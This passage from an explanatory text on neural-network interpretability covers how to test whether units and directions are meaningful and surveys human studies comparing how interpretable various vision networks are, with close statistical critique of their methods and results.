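| Units are the natural parts of this layer | Random directions, and directions found by other methods, in the same layer |
| Training produced this structure | The same analysis of an untrained copy of the network |
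| These units form a module | Random groups of the same size from the same layer |
| This unit has the job described | Other units with similar activations, switched off in the same way |

The choice of sample matters because a large layer will contain some convincing examples by accident. If 5% of units looked meaningful by chance, a layer of 256 would contain about 13 of them, enough to fill a figure. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing every unit, as Bau and colleagues did in the rotation experiment, or by drawing units at random. Suppose raters judge 60 of 100 random units and 45 of 100 random directions to be meaningful. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is just large enough to be convincing, but it would be inconclusive with only ten of each.

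An intervention is most convincing when the researcher predicts its result in advance, as Leavitt and Morcos recommend. For a snow unit, the researcher might predict that removing it will reduce accuracy on ski resorts but not on bedrooms, and that strengthening it will make the network more likely to label other mountain scenes as ski resorts. Testing several strengths is also useful, because a direction's effect may change with how strongly it is applied.

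Researchers can apply the same intervention to units and directions. To remove a direction v of length 1 from a layer's activations, they replace φ(x) with

φ(x) − (φ(x) · v) v

If v is a single unit, removing it sets the unit to zero. Researchers can then remove the snow unit, a principal component and a random direction separately, choosing or scaling them so that each removal changes the activations by the same amount. If removing the random direction impairs recognition of ski resorts as much as removing the snow unit does, the test gives no reason to treat the unit, rather than the random direction, as one of the network's parts, even if the unit's top ten photographs all show snow.

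## Comparing whole networks by how interpretable their units are

Researchers can score a random sample of a network's units for interpretability, average the scores, and compare the average with another network's. The comparison could help someone choose between two networks that do the same job about equally well. It could also show whether networks become harder to understand as they grow.

### From unit scores to a network score

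The network's score is usually a plain average:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n units tested. In a forced-choice task, each s is the share of trials that people got right. When Elhage and colleagues reported the share of neurons that their raters accepted in each language model, they were calculating the same average, with every score either 0 or 1.

The result of comparing two networks depends on how researchers sample their units. Suppose network A has an early layer of 100 units that score 90% on average and a late layer of 900 units that score 70%, while both layers of network B average 75%. If the researchers draw units at random from the whole network, about nine in ten come from the late layer, so A scores about 72%, which is lower than B. If they pick a layer at random first and then a unit within it, A scores about 80%, which is higher than B.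 Both methods are valid, but the first measures the average over units and the second measures the average over layers.

Averaging unit scores also makes sense only if units are the right parts to score. If a network represents recognisable things along directions that don't line up with its units, its average will be low even though people could understand those directions.

### Nine networks of different sizes

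In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel were the first to use human participants to compare how interpretable different networks are. They had two reasons to expect scale to make units more interpretable. A larger network has more units, so fewer features should have to share each one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people use too.

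The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. They also differed in design and training. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million or so, and another was trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool a network.

The researchers drew about 84 units from each network, or 767 in all, by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. In GoogLeNet they sampled only the last layers of each block, and in the vision transformers only one type of layer. Thirty online workers judged each unit in the usual forced-choice task. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

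Every network scored about 80% with photographs as references, although the networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. No gap reached the 10 percentage points that the researchers had decided would matter in practice. They concluded that neither size, training data, architecture nor training method makes units easier to interpret, and that anyone who wants an interpretable network will have to design for it.

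The study was too imprecise to rule out small effects. In a pilot, the standard deviation was about 15 points, so the average of 84 units would have a standard error of 1.6 points (15 / √84), and a difference between two networks would have a 95% margin of error of about ±4.5 points. Most of this error comes from the choice of units, so asking more people about the same units would barely reduce it. Spreading the same 2,520 answers per network over 2,520 units would roughly halve it. Zimmermann and colleagues later avoided the problem by averaging their automated score over every unit.

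Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in all seven networks tested with both. But units that were easy to interpret with photographs were often not easy with synthetic images, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.46. A network's score therefore depends on which kind of image participants see.

The scores also describe only the extremes of each unit's range. The researchers repeated the task on two networks with less extreme query images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. About 13,000 of 1.3 million photographs would activate a unit more than an image at that level. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and close to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy. Two networks are too few to tell whether the ranking of all nine networks would stay the same.

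### A control with uninformative images

If answering by elimination is easier for some networks than for others, their raw forced-choice scores aren't comparable. Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, published in May 2026. In trials for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000). These images reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit, so people relying on them should have scored 50%.

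Sixty-two participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance. The researchers subtracted these baselines from the scores in the 2023 study, which reversed the ranking of the two networks.

Subtraction is not the only possible correction, and it puts a network with a high baseline at a disadvantage. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline, whereas ViT-B/32 could have gained 46.4. Another option is to adapt the earlier correction for guessing by replacing the 50% chance level with the baseline b. The share of trials in which participants understand the strong references is then

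k = (score − b) / (1 − b)

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with middling images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtraction puts ViT-B/32 ahead by 3.4 points, while division puts ResNet-50 ahead by 0.6 points, which is nearly a tie. Sampling error makes even this reversal uncertain. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, read the 83% off a chart, with a margin of about 2 points either way. If the 80% has a similar margin, the 3.4-point lead has a margin of about 4 points.

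The control is good evidence that raw forced-choice scores can mislead in comparisons between networks, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable of the two. Nobody has measured baselines for the other seven networks, so small differences among them are equally uncertain.

### Scoring directions instead of units

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* also reports what happened when the same group compared two networks by their directions. The researchers began with 80 units in each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each unit, they did the following:

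1. Take the 300 photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Find ten directions in the unit's layer that together approximately rebuild the layer's activations for those photographs, using only positive weights and positive amounts of each direction.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Run the forced-choice task on the unit with one group of people and on the direction with another.

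The researchers tried to make elimination harder by choosing weakly activating references from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. This was meant to stop people from solving a trial just by noticing that only one side showed monkeys. After looking through the trials, the researchers thought this had only partly worked.

| | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
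|---|---|---|
| Units | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Directions | 85.1% | 81.5% |

The networks are about equal on units, but ResNet-50 leads by a statistically significant 3.6 points on directions. The researchers suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, so testing its units one at a time underestimates how interpretable it is. This is supported by their finding that its directions were spread over more units than VGG16's.

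However, keeping only one direction out of ten makes the task easier. If a unit responds to dog faces and flowers, the method may keep a direction for dog faces and leave flowers out of the test. The effect would be largest in a network with many such units. The result fits the idea that ResNet-50's units are more mixed, but the 85.1% score does not cover everything its layers represent. The researchers recommend applying the method to a whole layer's activations in future work.

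### Clicking and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* drops the forced choice in its comparison of newer networks. It tests six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

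The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network to obtain features. They chose one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories, using the same photographs for every network. For each photograph, they selected the three features that mattered most to a classifier built on the network, leaving out any feature active on more than 10% of the small pieces into which the network divides its images. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. The scores therefore cover features that a network relies on for these photographs, whereas the 2023 scores cover units drawn at random from many layers.

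For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine top activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature fired. They then either clicked on a new photograph where they thought the feature would fire, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

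To score a click, the researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph and found the share p of its pixels with values no higher than the one clicked. They also found the same share for the heatmap's mean value, m. The score is

0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If a feature fires in a small area, 80% of the pixels might lie below the mean. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the pixels would then score 0.75.

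Random clicking would score 0.35 on average in this example, not the 0.5 that the researchers treat as chance. A random click lands below the mean 80% of the time, scoring 0.25 on average, and above the mean 20% of the time, scoring 0.75 on average. Random clicking would score closer to 0.5 on a feature with a more even heatmap, so the scoring is slightly harsh on features that fire in a small area.

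However, someone who has learned nothing about a feature may click on the main object rather than at random, and this will work better for networks whose features usually fire there. This shortcut remains even though the task has no wrong alternative to eliminate. A group that clicked without seeing any evidence about the feature would have given each network a baseline, as the middling images did for the forced-choice task, but the paper reports no such group.

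The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they used a version of CLIP to score how well each description matched small crops of the areas where the feature fired most in the nine top photographs. These scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched descriptions and crops averaged 0.19. To measure agreement, they encoded each description as a list of numbers and averaged the cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

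Unlike kappa, this measure of agreement has no correction for chance. If most of a network's features concern animals, descriptions of two different features may be fairly similar. Comparing descriptions of unrelated features within each network would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

### Results for six networks

The table gives the median scores for each network and the average confidence ratings. The researchers scored the clicks twice, once with heatmaps from each of two methods.

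| Network | Clicks | Clicks, second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

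ViT-B scored significantly higher than all four foundation models on clicks and on descriptions. The researchers conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size, but they tested only one supervised network of that size. The smaller ViT-S was less than one point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on clicks, and behind both with the second heatmap method. The results are therefore weak evidence for a general difference between the two kinds of training.

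Changing the heatmap method also shrinks ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model from 6.3 points to 1.4. These methods estimate where a feature fires by altering parts of the photograph and measuring the effect on the activation, and their estimates can differ. ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP is much larger and remains with either method.

Two other checks supported these results. The researchers trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, and between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in it. Restricting the analysis to these features changed no network's click score by more than 3.3 points. They also rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models, because CLIP was used for scoring and was also one of the networks under test. With all six, both supervised networks still ranked highest and SigLIP lowest.

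DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings, but it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People can apparently feel sure about features that they locate badly and describe differently, which is good evidence that confidence ratings can't replace a test. The ratings are weak evidence that people find DINOv2 especially clear, because only 0.3 points separated the highest and lowest networks and ViT-B came a close second. Other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable ones.

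The researchers found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and describe the two as largely unrelated. But with six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification accuracy, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for accuracy at labelling image regions. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with the correlation of about −0.5 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across hundreds of networks.

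The concentration of a network's features within an image predicted the click scores better, with a correlation of 0.91. Features that fire in one small area may be easier to understand because they give people something definite to look at. But the correlation comes from six networks that differ in many other ways, and the researchers measured concentration on the same kind of heatmap that they used to score the clicks. In the 2023 study, concentration did not predict which units people found easy.

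The study covers only each network's last layer. This could matter a lot for CLIP, because the 2023 study found that later layers tended to score higher than earlier ones in the two networks trained with CLIP's method on 400 million images. Nearly all the networks were also the same size, so we can't tell whether the differences would persist in larger ones. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same gap between supervised and foundation models using a click task, but all three researchers also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

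### Which comparisons hold up

Automated scores can rank the same kinds of network differently. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer called ViT, using three collections of photographs. ViT came first in all nine combinations of autoencoder and collection on one of their scores, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are.

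Their other main score adapts the description test used for language-model features. A language model writes and tests the descriptions using captions of small parts of each image. On this score, ViT came last with two of the three types of autoencoder. SigLIP came first with one type and last with another, on every collection. A network's rank on the same score therefore depended on which type of autoencoder the researchers used to find its features.

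This result is not strong evidence against ViT-B's lead in the human tests, because the captions can lose visual detail and Chiaburu and colleagues checked the description score against only 16 people, on two features. The correlation was 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). But the result does mean that an automated ranking of these networks can't yet replace a human one.

Comparisons between networks are most reliable when the gap is large and appears in several tests. Differences of two or three points usually depend on the method.

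| Comparison | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs help people more than synthetic images | The network | The same result in all seven networks tested |
| More training data does not make a network more interpretable | The task, and features instead of units | No sign of a benefit: four foundation models scored below ViT-B |
| Larger networks are not more interpretable | The task, and features instead of units | Unsettled: ViT-B beat the smaller ViT-S on clicks and agreement, but this is one pair |
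| ResNet-50 scores higher than ViT-B/32 | The baseline | Reversed by subtraction, nearly tied after division |
| ResNet-50 and VGG16 are about equal | Directions instead of units | ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points |
| ViT-B scores higher than DINOv2 and SigLIP | The task and the heatmaps | Held in one group's human tests, but not on every automated score |
| ViT-B scores higher than CLIP and DINOv3 | The heatmaps | The lead on clicks fell to less than two points |
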